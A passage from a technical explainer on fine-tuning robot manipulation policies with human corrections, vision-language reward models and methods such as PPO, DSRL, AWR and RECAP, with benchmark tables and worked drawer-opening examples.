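| PA-RL, which copies actions that a learned value model has improved | No | 71.3% |
| ConRFT | Yes | 96.3% |

The paper gives the practice time as 45 to 90 minutes, although two tasks took less. The success rate for opening a drawer rose from 30 to 100 percent in 15 minutes. HIL-SERL usually needs more than two hours of practice but got only as much as ConRFT, so its low score doesn't contradict its earlier results. The comparison mostly shows the value of starting from a policy that already works some of the time.

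Chen and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's weaker results partly to inconsistent corrections. When people hung a decorative knot, for example, they inserted it at varying angles, so the policy had conflicting examples to copy. Reward-based training can favour whichever angle works best.

### What a takeover reveals about intent

A takeover is good evidence that the operator disliked where the rollout was heading, and it shows one way to continue that they found acceptable, but it doesn't identify the original mistake. ConRFT sends 10 commands a second, so an operator who takes half a second to react will start five commands late, and the original mistake may have happened well before that.

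The reason for a takeover may be unclear. The operator may have expected a collision, thought the robot was too slow, or wanted to finish early. The absence of a takeover is also weak evidence of approval, since the operator may have looked away or been unable to see the problem.

HIL-SERL and ConRFT take their rewards mainly from the success classifier and don't penalise the behaviour that made the operator step in. Suppose an operator stops the arm just before it hits a mug, then finishes opening the drawer. The system records a success, with no penalty for heading towards the mug. If knocking over the mug doesn't stop the drawer from opening, the policy may return to that route when it practises alone. A designer who cares about the mug should add a penalty for hitting it, and could ask the operator to record the reason for each takeover.

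Operator rescues can also inflate the estimated value of bad situations, because the value model may attribute to the policy successes that depended on the operator. Luo and colleagues warn HIL-SERL users against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. Short corrections that let the robot finish by itself make this error less likely.

Even good corrections don't fix a bad success classifier. Chen and colleagues warn that a ConRFT policy could learn to put its gripper in positions that the classifier mislabels as successful.

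### How much human time each method needs

| Feedback | Human time reported | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: comparisons | 3–5 seconds each, 30 minutes to 5 hours in total | One simulated task or game |
| Ding and colleagues: comparisons | 10–20 seconds each, or about 3–6 hours per 1,000 | One round across up to 20 simulated tasks |
| HIL-SERL: corrections | About 5 minutes for classifier data, 20–30 demonstrations, then usually 1–2.5 hours of training | One real task |
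| ConRFT: corrections | 20–30 demonstrations, then 15–90 minutes of practice | One real task |

The training times for corrections include computation and pauses, so they overstate how long the operator spends steering. In HIL-SERL, takeovers became shorter and eventually stopped. But someone has to be there to notice when the robot needs help, whereas people can compare videos later, from anywhere, with little instruction.

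Comparisons can be quicker than writing a reward. OpenAI reports that teaching a simulated robot to backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Writing a reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

However, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. A simulator can run those hours much faster than real time, but a physical robot can't. For a real robot, an hour or two of corrections is therefore likely to be a better use of a person's time, if they can do the task themselves. People can't demonstrate a backflip with a 3D mouse, so comparisons in simulation are more practical for a task like that.

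## Score the robot with a vision-language reward model

A person can label a rollout in a few seconds, but one round of training can need hundreds of labels, and each new task needs a new set. Scoring every moment of a rollout instead of only its end would take far longer. Coded rewards avoid the labelling, but they need measurements that aren't available in a real kitchen.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A team can give a VLM the instruction "open the middle drawer" and the video of a rollout, and ask it for a score. The same model can also score tasks involving a T-shirt, and neither object needs sensors. HIL-SERL's success classifier also works from camera images, but the team has to train a new one for each task.

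A reward model can judge a robot's attempts in place of a person, but someone still has to reset the scene between attempts, for example by closing the drawer. That person could often press a key to record success or failure while there. Reward models therefore help most when a team has many tasks, wants a score at every step, or wants to score thousands of old recordings.

### What the model can output

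Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey these models and sort them partly by what they predict. For the drawer, the main options are:

| Output | Question the model answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Is the middle drawer open? | Partial attempts earn nothing |
| Progress | How much of the task is done, from 0 to 1? | A score of 0.6 should mean the same thing in every rollout |
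| Change in progress | Is the task further along than a moment ago? | Small errors build up over a rollout |
| Ranking | Which of these two rollouts is better? | Training still needs a number |

A designer can convert some of these into others. For example, subtracting successive progress scores gives the change in progress, and a model can learn a numerical score from rankings. Rankings are often easiest to collect because people and models compare two attempts more reliably than they score one.

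### Turning successes into failures

Robot datasets consist mostly of demonstrations, which nearly always succeed. A reward model trained on them could learn to give everything full marks. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failures out of the successful videos in two ways:

- **Changing the instruction.** One video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video would show partial progress. If it had been to clean the pot, the video would show none.
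- **Cutting the video short.** The instruction stays the same, but the video ends early, so the pepper may never reach the pot.

GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the false instructions, a smaller language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini rejected any that didn't fit. The researchers also used real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot tests that people had scored. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on 45,072 examples to predict a score from 1 to 5:

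| Score | State at the end of the rollout |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the instruction |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

The rubric considers only the final state, so a robot that dropped the portafilter along the way could still earn a 5.

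For the benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 episodes with task descriptions that didn't appear in training. A person checked the score of every episode. The error is the average distance from the correct score, so a model that gives 4, 1 and 5 to episodes deserving 5, 1 and 3 has an error of 1. Some of the results were:

| Rank | Model | Error overall | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
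| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

For comparison, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. The best model roughly halves that.

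GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because it helped create and check the synthetic labels, and the people verifying the scores could see its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people had set the scores, the ordinary Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini. The commercial models also date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

Errors vary widely between robots, which the averages don't show. RoboReward 8B has an error of 1.394 on a set of towel tasks for a two-armed robot, about twice its overall error. The top-ranked model may therefore not be the best one for a team with an unusual robot.

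Removing the synthetic failures from the training data raised the 4B model's overall error from 0.845 to 1.450, and removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. Some of this benefit comes from the training data resembling the benchmark, which also contains synthetic failures. On RoboArena the synthetic failures made almost no difference, presumably because the training data already included more than 7,000 real episodes from the same source.

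### From accurate scores to better policies

Lee and colleagues chose a progress score after an experiment in Robomimic, a simulator for robot arms. They trained VLMs to predict success, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five levels, and used each type of prediction as the reward for fine-tuning policies on three tasks. Both predicted progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's success signal, while the predicted success label did significantly worse.

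The simulator's signal was also yes-or-no, so the format alone can't explain the result. A plausible reason is that mistakes do more harm in a yes-or-no label. When a success model is wrong, it gives full reward to a failure or none to a success, whereas a progress model can be off by one level and still score most successes above most failures.

The researchers then took progress models from different stages of training, measured their errors on unseen rollouts, and used each to fine-tune policies. More accurate models produced more successful policies (r = 0.83).

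This is good evidence for rejecting a very inaccurate reward model before using it to train a robot, but weaker evidence for choosing between two good ones. The comparison covered only three simulated tasks, and it included models that had barely begun training, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. Average error also counts mistakes of the same size equally, even though a policy may repeat some much more often than others.

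Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on a real robot arm with three sources of reward. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human success labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

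Across both tasks, the policies trained on human labels succeeded 33 times out of 40, compared with 26 for RoboReward and 11 for Gemini. The gap between human labels and RoboReward could be due to chance, but the gap between RoboReward and Gemini probably isn't.

Human labeling would also take little time here. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, and a rollout took at most 70 steps, so there were at least 86 rollouts per task. If most of them ran to the limit, a person spending ten seconds on each could label them all in about 15 minutes. For a single short task, human labels may still be the better choice.

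Gemini's mistakes help explain its poor result. It gave a 5 to a rollout in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the robot opened the drawer. Training on that pair would favour missing the handle. When the researchers asked for a description of the first video, Gemini described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. They suggest that it inferred a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

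### How Robometer learns from failures

Robotics labs have many unscored recordings of failed attempts. People might disagree about how much progress a robot has made if it grips a drawer, loses it and grips it again, but they would agree that an attempt that opens the drawer is better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., RSS 2026) uses comparisons like this to train a reward model on failures as well as successes.

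Their dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, simulators and people. The model starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that a video's length can't give away which attempt succeeded. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_prog + L_pref + L_succ

- **Progress (L_prog).** Frame t of a demonstration with T frames has a target of t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The model assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress, and the loss is small when the probability is concentrated around the target. The average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities, is the progress score.
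- **Preference (L_pref).** The model estimates the probability that the first video follows the instruction better than the second. As in DPO, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer.
- **Success (L_succ).** The model predicts for each frame whether the task is complete. In a demonstration the target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for the rest. Because successful frames are rare, training gives them extra weight.

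Robometer's preference output depends on both videos together, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, which is computed for each video separately. During practice there is only one video to score, so fine-tuning uses the progress and success outputs instead. The preference loss improves those outputs indirectly, by changing the network that all three share.

The comparisons come from three sources, and none of them needs new human judgements:

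1. **Different outcomes.** Two recordings have the same instruction, and training prefers the success to the failure, or the higher progress score to the lower one.
2. **Different instructions.** A video of a robot opening a drawer competes with one of a robot folding a towel, under the instruction "open the drawer". The towel video also gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
3. **Rewound videos.** Part of a demonstration plays forwards and then backwards, so the drawer opens and closes again. Training prefers the normal version, and the rewound one gets falling progress targets.

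Liang and colleagues tested each part's contribution using 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which were in the training data. "Follows time" is the correlation between the progress score and elapsed time in successful videos. "Ranks outcomes" measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts, where 1 is perfect. The gap is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

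| Training | Follows time | Ranks outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons but no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| The same, without a pretrained VLM | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The progress-only model tracked progress in successful videos almost perfectly, but it gave failures nearly the same final score as successes. Training a policy on those scores would do little to favor success over failure. A smooth, rising curve on a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is good.

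Robometer's larger dataset seems to have helped at least as much as its new method. RoboReward's 4B model scored 0.50 on ranking outcomes, while Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on its own.

### Robometer against RoboReward on a robot

The ranking improvements also led to faster policy learning in simulation. On two unfamiliar tasks, policies trained with the full Robometer method needed a quarter to half as much practice as those trained with a success-only reward.

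For the main real-robot test, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, with each reward model. Practice on the first task took about 45 minutes. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Before | RoboReward-4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in the pot, then the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Liang and colleagues think the results on the bowl task differed because RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot did an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. In this setup the reward model also determined when a rollout ended, so a false top score rewarded the mistake and stopped the attempt before the robot could correct it. On the second task, it also determined when the robot should move on from the corn to the lid, so a mistake at the first stage could spoil the next.

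The bowl result by itself is 17 successes against 11, which could be chance. The second task, with 14 against 4, is more convincing. But the test asked RoboReward to do a job it wasn't designed for, since Lee and colleagues trained it to score complete episodes, and it used the 4B model, which did worse than the 8B one on their benchmark. (Liang and colleagues chose it because it was the strongest alternative in their own tests.)

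Robometer is trained on mismatched instructions to reduce this kind of mistake, but Luo and colleagues later found that fine-tuning a policy with Robometer's rewards made wrong-object failures more common.

Robometer can also score existing data. In an offline reinforcement learning test on a mix of expert and clumsy recordings, its scores led to 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative, averaged over two tasks. The model can also detect failures.

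A team that has recorded its own robot's failures can probably do better by also fine-tuning the reward model on them. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot failures and corrections. Robometer's ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, and the gap between its rewards for successes and failures roughly doubled. An ordinary Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on the same data scored only 0.07 on ranking.

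### One score or several

Robometer produces several outputs from one network. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains three separate models from the same 8-billion-parameter VLM. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one predicts whether the task is complete, and one compares the current image with an earlier one and outputs +1 or −1.

They used each as the reward for fine-tuning π0.5, a successor to π0, on simulated tasks from ManiSkill3:

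| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Change in progress | 56.6% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

These differences are small. Each figure comes from one trained policy, and repeated evaluations typically varied by 1 to 3 percentage points, so the exact order is uncertain. Even the simulator's reward added only about 5 points, which left little room for improvement from a learned reward.

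Adding the three scores together did worse than using any one of them, perhaps because a −1 for moving backwards and a 0.6 for progress aren't on the same scale. The progress reward is also the current level of progress at each step, so rewarding the signed change in progress between steps might have worked better.

The comparison model is also slow. A progress score took about 0.36 seconds, but a comparison took about 7 seconds because the model first writes out its reasoning. A robot that receives ten commands a second would receive 70 in that time. Wu and colleagues computed a score only once every 10 steps and reused it in between. Scoring twice as often didn't consistently help.

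On real robots, they used the progress scores to choose data for imitation, which avoids the delay. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 rollouts, copied the best ones several times, cut others off shortly after their highest score and discarded the rest. Training on this data raised success on every task, for example from 47 to 62 percent at opening a drawer and from 8 to 88 percent at pulling out a tissue. Selecting the data with an ordinary Qwen3-VL worked better for the tissue task, reaching 95 percent, but cut drawer success to 18 percent. These results support using a specialised model to filter data, but they don't test it as a reward for reinforcement learning on a real robot.

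### Why elapsed time is an imperfect measure

Robometer and Large Reward Models both label a frame's progress mainly by how far through the demonstration it comes, so every frame gets a label without anyone looking at it. But if a demonstrator takes 25 steps to reach the drawer handle, hesitates for 20 and needs another 15 to open it, the label rises from 0.42 to 0.75 during the hesitation, even though the task hasn't advanced. A second demonstrator who doesn't hesitate reaches the handle at 0.63, so the same image gets a different label.

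The progress model from Wu and colleagues shows how noisy such labels can be. Its average error against the time-based labels was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of about 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over time, as the training frames were. The model had still learned something useful about progress, since its pairwise accuracy against the simulator's own signals was 80 to 93 percent on new rollouts.

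A reward learned from the order of frames can still help. *RFTF* (Shu, Lin and Wang, 2025) trained a model on the assumption that each frame of a successful demonstration is worth more than the one before. In a simulated test with chains of five tasks, fine-tuning with this reward raised the average number of tasks completed per chain from 4.283 to 4.296, while fine-tuning on success alone lowered it to 4.225. The gain is tiny, but the model's score fell when the robot fumbled a grasp, so the score didn't depend only on elapsed time.

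A bigger problem is that successful demonstrations contain few stalls or setbacks, which are common when a robot practises. In an example from *Event2Reward* (2026), a robot repeatedly tries and fails to pick up a fork. In one from *Grana* (2026), a robot loses a screw, carries a drill to the empty hole, puts the drill back and returns for the screw. It spends 19 seconds on this without getting any closer to finishing. *Grana*'s training label therefore stays at 6/9 until the screw is in, then rises to 7/9, whereas a label based on elapsed time would keep rising throughout.

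Rewound videos teach a model that progress can fall, but real mistakes don't look like successes in reverse. When a robot drops a mug, the mug falls and may break, while a rewound video shows the gripper carefully carrying it back to where it started. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 episodes of two logistics tasks and marked the real errors, such as empty grasps and dropped objects. Their progress labels fall during an error and rise again as the robot recovers. However, a formula sets the rate of the fall, so the labels only roughly measure how much a mistake matters.

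Their model also keeps a memory of earlier frames, because one image may not show how far a task has progressed. A robot picking up the second of two identical cups can look just like one picking up the first.

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a single progress number. One VLM split each task into steps and wrote reward code for them, while another judged only whether the current step was complete. Policies trained from scratch on 75 simulated tasks averaged 49 percent success with this method, compared with 4 to 12 percent for five visual progress rewards, including Robometer and RoboReward.

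That comparison favors RoboStep because its code reads object positions from the simulator, while the other rewards had only images. Training from scratch also produces a lot of random movement, which looks nothing like the demonstrations used to train most progress models. A fairer test used the same reward code in both versions, with the simulator checking the steps. Activating one step's reward at a time, with a bonus for finishing it, gave 68 percent success on a subset of tasks, compared with 43 percent when all the rewards were active at once. Dividing a task into steps therefore seems to help, but a real robot would need another source for the reward within each step.

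### What the video leaves out

Like a human rater, a reward model can't score what the images don't show. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand around a cup, which can look the same from a distance whether the fingers are not touching the cup, touching it lightly or gripping it firmly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't measure contact forces or grasp stability, and may miss failures that depend on them until the effects become visible.

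If a robot yanks the drawer hard enough to strain its runners, the video may show only a drawer that opened quickly, and a progress model would score the yank at least as highly as a gentle pull.

Other sensors can fill some of these gaps. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a force sensor in the wrist measures the total load but can't identify which finger is touching what. Touch sensors in the fingers can, although noise and drift make them less reliable. The gripper's opening and motor current suggest that it is holding something but don't confirm that the grip is stable.

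For the drawer, a designer could take the reward model's progress score and subtract a penalty whenever the wrist force sensor reads more than, say, 30 newtons. Liang and colleagues suggest training an additional output to recognise unsafe states, which someone would first have to label. That output might recognise a mug near the edge of a counter, but the designer would still need the force sensor to detect strain on the drawer runners.

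## Choose the training method and how far the policy may move

Every score described so far, from a human label to a video model, can miss something people care about, so a designer has to decide how far training may move the policy to raise the score. The choice of training method also matters because each method limits the change differently.

### The objective and its solution

Most methods try to maximise some version of this objective:

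J(π) = average of R(ζ) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

- **R(ζ)** is the return of rollout ζ, averaged over the rollouts that the new policy π produces.
- **KL(π, π_ref)** is the KL divergence from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)) over the same rollouts, so it starts at 0 and grows as the policy favours rollouts that used to be rare.
- **β** is the price of that change, in units of return.

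The policy with the highest J is

π_new(ζ) = π_ref(ζ) × exp(R(ζ) / β) / Z

Each rollout's new probability is its old probability times exp(return/β), divided by Z, the total of these products over all rollouts, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, rearrange the solution to get R(ζ) = β × log(π_new(ζ) / π_ref(ζ)) + β × log Z, which is also the step that DPO relies on. Substituting this into the objective leaves

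J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π_new)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two policies match, so J is highest when π is π_new.

This derivation assumes that the policy controls which rollout happens. That assumption fails if, for example, a handle slips at random, so practical methods usually apply a similar rule to single actions, multiplying each action's old probability by exp(advantage/β).

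### Three rollouts at two values of β

Suppose the reference policy opens the drawer gently in 60 percent of rollouts, yanks it and spills the contents in 10 percent, and fails to grip it in 30 percent. The returns are those from the earlier drawer example, where the success label doesn't account for the spill.

| Rollout | Return | Before | β = 50 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens gently | −40 | 60% | 77.4% | 23.0% |
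| Yanks and spills | −25 | 10% | 17.4% | 77.0% |
| Never gets a grip | −140 | 30% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Average return | | −68.5 | −42.6 | −28.5 |

Only differences between returns matter, so we can set the gentle opening's factor to 1. With β at 50, the yank's factor is then exp(15/50) = 1.35 and the failure's is exp(−100/50) = 0.14. Multiplying these factors by the old probabilities gives 0.600, 0.135 and 0.041, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages in the table.

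At β = 50, training removes most of the failures and adds some yanks. At β = 5, it removes the remaining failures but replaces most of the gentle openings with yanks. The average return and the labelled success rate are both higher at β = 5, even though only 23 percent of rollouts there are gentle openings, the behaviour people wanted. The share of gentle openings peaks at 78 percent, when β is about 38.

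Return differences have little effect on the policy when they are much smaller than β and dominate when they are much larger. In this example, the 100 points between opening the drawer and failing reflect something people care about, but the 15 points between a gentle opening and a yank mostly come from something the label leaves out. A good β is larger than the differences the designer distrusts and smaller than the ones they trust. It also depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

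### Unstated habits and repeated rounds

Demonstrators have habits that nobody wrote into the reward. Suppose they kept well away from a mug in nine out of ten openings. If a route close to the mug takes just as long, the exact solution keeps the ratio at nine to one for any β. If the close route is 10 steps shorter, its share of openings rises from 10 percent to 12 percent at β = 50, and to 45 percent at β = 5.

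A small step therefore protects unstated habits that reduce the robot's reward, while a large step leaves only the reward to protect them. But a small step also preserves fumbling, hesitation and anything else the demonstrators did badly. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because changing a network to improve one movement can alter others that have nothing to do with the reward.

Small steps can also add up. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the factors multiply, and ten rounds at β = 50 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 5. Keeping the original reference policy throughout avoids this. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the pretrained model instead of the previous round's policy, and report that this helps avoid drift. Restarting doesn't keep the reference completely constant, because the training data still includes rollouts from newer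 policies.

### PPO and GRPO: practise, update, discard

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, runs the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action with a value model, and adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the advantage. The ratio is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the robot collected the data, and clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose the robot grips the handle squarely half the time, that grip has an advantage of +28, and ε is 0.2. Raising the grip's probability from 50 to 60 percent increases the objective, but raising it further doesn't increase the objective any more. PPO then needs fresh rollouts for the next update. Clipping limits each update but not the total change across updates, so a designer who wants the policy to stay near the reference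 policy also needs a KL penalty.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does not use a value model. It runs a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures get −0.58. Leaving out the value model saves memory and avoids its errors, but in this simple form every action in an attempt gets the same advantage.

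Both methods learn from what the current policy does, so they suit simulators that can run many robots at once. Zang and colleagues used such methods to train a single model that succeeded in 97.66 percent of attempts across 25 ManiSkill tasks. They also trained a separate policy for each of six RoboTwin tasks and averaged 84.63 percent success, an improvement of about 64 percentage points.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, found that PPO outperformed GRPO and DPO on a simulated pick-and-place task. They suspect that GRPO's advantages become unstable because every movement changes the scene, and that the study's simple reward gave DPO too little information to rank attempts. They tested one task with two training runs per method, and GRPO has worked well elsewhere, including in *SimpleVLA-RL*.

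Their PPO runs needed about 42 hours on a single A100 GPU. Sharing most of one network between the policy and the value model cut memory use from 81.3 to 44.4 gigabytes. Training on 140 demonstrations first roughly halved the practice required.

A physical robot can't practise as easily as a simulated one. The instructors of Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, warn that these methods need a massive number of rollouts, that many papers don't report how many they used, and that the results are limited to training in simulation.

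Another difficulty is that PPO and GRPO need the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for the many VLAs that use diffusion or flow matching. These models start from random noise and turn it into a movement over several steps. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network that adds a known amount of randomness at each of ten steps, which makes the probability of each step easy to compute.

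### DSRL: choose the noise

Diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL) leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and learns which noise to give it. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The noise is normally random. If the denoising procedure is fixed, the noise and the current situation together determine the movement. Suppose half of the noise vectors lead to a square grip on the drawer handle and half to a poor one. DSRL trains a small policy to use the situation to pick a vector from the good half. As *OGPO* (2026) explains, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the noise as the "action". *OGPO* also tests a version that considers several noise vectors, picks the one with the highest estimated return, and partly imitates past successes.

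This method leaves the VLA's billions of weights unchanged, so training can't damage what they already encode. As long as the small policy outputs noise like that used in pretraining, the robot can only make movements it could already make.

However, DSRL doesn't limit how often the robot makes each movement. If 10 percent of the noise vectors lead to a yank and the reward favours yanking, the robot could learn to yank every time. DSRL protects against movements the pretrained policy would never produce, but only weakly against overusing a bad movement the policy sometimes produces.

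*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) describes two practical drawbacks of DSRL. The method trains a noise policy and 2–10 value networks, which takes a lot of tuning. It also fails when applied directly to VLAs that output many movements at once, because the space of possible noise is so large. The usual workaround is to repeat the same noise for every movement in a sequence, but the model wasn't pretrained on repeated noise. The paper instead proposes searching for a single noise vector that works well in every situation. This needs no extra network but can't adapt the noise to the robot's observations.

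### Advantage-weighted regression: copy the good parts harder

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) applies the KL solution almost directly. It copies recorded actions, as imitation learning does, but weights each action's loss by exp(advantage/β). In the drawer example, the square grip has an advantage of +28 and the poor grip has −28. At β = 50, their weights are 1.75 and 0.57, so a policy that used each grip half the time would learn to use the square one 75 percent of the time. At β = 5, the weights are 270 and 0.004, and the policy would almost never use the poor grip.

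Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is simple and stable, can reuse old rollouts and demonstrations, and doesn't need the probability of an action. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* uses it to train real robots that have to move to get a better look at something. Extra sensors help estimate the advantages during training.

AWR's weakness is that it gives most of the weight to a small part of the data. Amin and colleagues describe it as a kind of filtered imitation because it learns very little from low-weight actions.

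### Advantage conditioning, step by step

The method behind π*0.6, which Amin and colleagues call RECAP, trains on good and bad actions alike and tells the policy which is which.

1. **Predict the return.** A value model with 670 million parameters receives the images and the instruction and predicts the return from that moment to the end of the attempt. It divides the possible returns into 201 bins and gives each a probability. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains the return the robot went on to get. The average of the bins, weighted by probability, is the value.
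2. **Estimate the advantage.** A program adds up the rewards over the next few steps, adds the value at the end of them, and subtracts the value at the start.
3. **Apply a threshold.** An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. During pretraining, the team set the threshold at the 30th percentile of the predicted values for the task.
4. **Add a text label.** The policy's input gains the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", placed after the instruction and before the actions.
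5. **Mark human corrections as positive.** The label is always positive when an operator took over, whatever the value model predicts.
6. **Train on everything.** The policy learns to reproduce every recorded action, given its label. The team leaves the label out of some examples at random, so that the policy also learns to act without one.
7. **Ask for good actions.** When the robot is working, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". The value model is no longer needed, so the robot runs as fast as before.

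Suppose 70 percent of the policy's actions in some situation count as positive. If the policy learns the labels perfectly, asking it for positive actions removes the other 30 percent and makes each remaining action 1.43 times as likely (1 / 0.7). If only 10 percent count as positive, each positive action becomes ten times as likely. The threshold therefore has much the same effect as β, and a stricter threshold moves the policy further.

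The label ignores how far an action's advantage exceeds the threshold, which can help when small differences in reward are misleading. If we treat each of the three drawer rollouts as a single action, their average return is −68.5, so the yank has an advantage of 43.5, the gentle opening 28.5 and the failure −71.5. With the threshold at 0, the yank and the gentle opening both count as positive and keep their original ratio, so the robot opens the drawer gently 86 percent of the time. That is more often than with any value of β in the exponential formula. But with the threshold at 35, only the yank counts as positive, and the robot yanks every time.

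The policy can also be set to exaggerate the difference between labelled and unlabelled behaviour when it runs. Amin and colleagues warn that a strong setting can make the robot's movements extreme and aggressive, and they preferred to adjust the threshold instead.

Marking every correction as positive is a judgement call. The researchers acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally, and taking over can disrupt the attempt. The researchers find corrections useful for large mistakes and for showing the robot something it wouldn't discover alone, but rely on the robot's own attempts for smaller improvements.

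### How well RECAP worked

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. RECAP more than doubled throughput on mixed laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version that had the same kind of pretraining but then only copied demonstrations of the task. Success was above 90 percent on every main task except mixed laundry. The robots also made espresso continuously for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

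RECAP also outperformed AWR and a version of PPO at folding T-shirts and shorts when all three learned from the same data. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. PPO stayed stable only when each update was very small, and then it barely improved. Neither did much better than the starting policy.

Physical Intelligence developed RECAP and ran the comparison itself. Its researchers note that the shared data may have helped the alternatives, because an improving RECAP policy had collected some of it. But old data handicaps PPO, which works best with fresh rollouts from the current policy. The result is good evidence for choosing RECAP when a team has a fixed set of mixed robot data, but it is weak evidence about how PPO performs in a simulator.

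RECAP did worse when trained without the robot's own attempts, so its gains didn't come only from demonstrations and corrections. It also needs a lot of computing, with each round of training taking an average of about 200 hours on an H100 GPU.

| Method | What training changes | What limits the change | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO | The policy's weights | Clipping per update, and a KL penalty if added | Cheap simulated practice |
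| DSRL | A small policy that picks the noise | What the frozen policy can produce | A diffusion policy that already succeeds sometimes |
| AWR | The policy's weights | β | Old or mixed data, with a simple setup |
| RECAP | The policy's weights | The threshold | Large VLAs with real demonstrations, rollouts and corrections |

### Which new conditions benefit

A policy may do well in the conditions it was trained in and fail in others. Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OpenVLA in simulation to put an object on a plate. They trained one version to imitate 16,000 demonstrations, by which point adding more no longer helped. They trained the other with PPO, using a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Training used 16 objects and 16 table surfaces.

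The researchers then changed one condition at a time. In the table, "kept" is the success rate under the new condition divided by the success rate under training conditions.

| Condition | Imitation | PPO | Imitation kept | PPO kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| New table surface | 72% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong texture over objects and robot | 56% | 63% | 71% | 67% |
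| Strong texture over the whole image | 51% | 67% | 65% | 71% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67% | 89% | 86% | 95% |
| New object | 45% | 71% | 58% | 76% |
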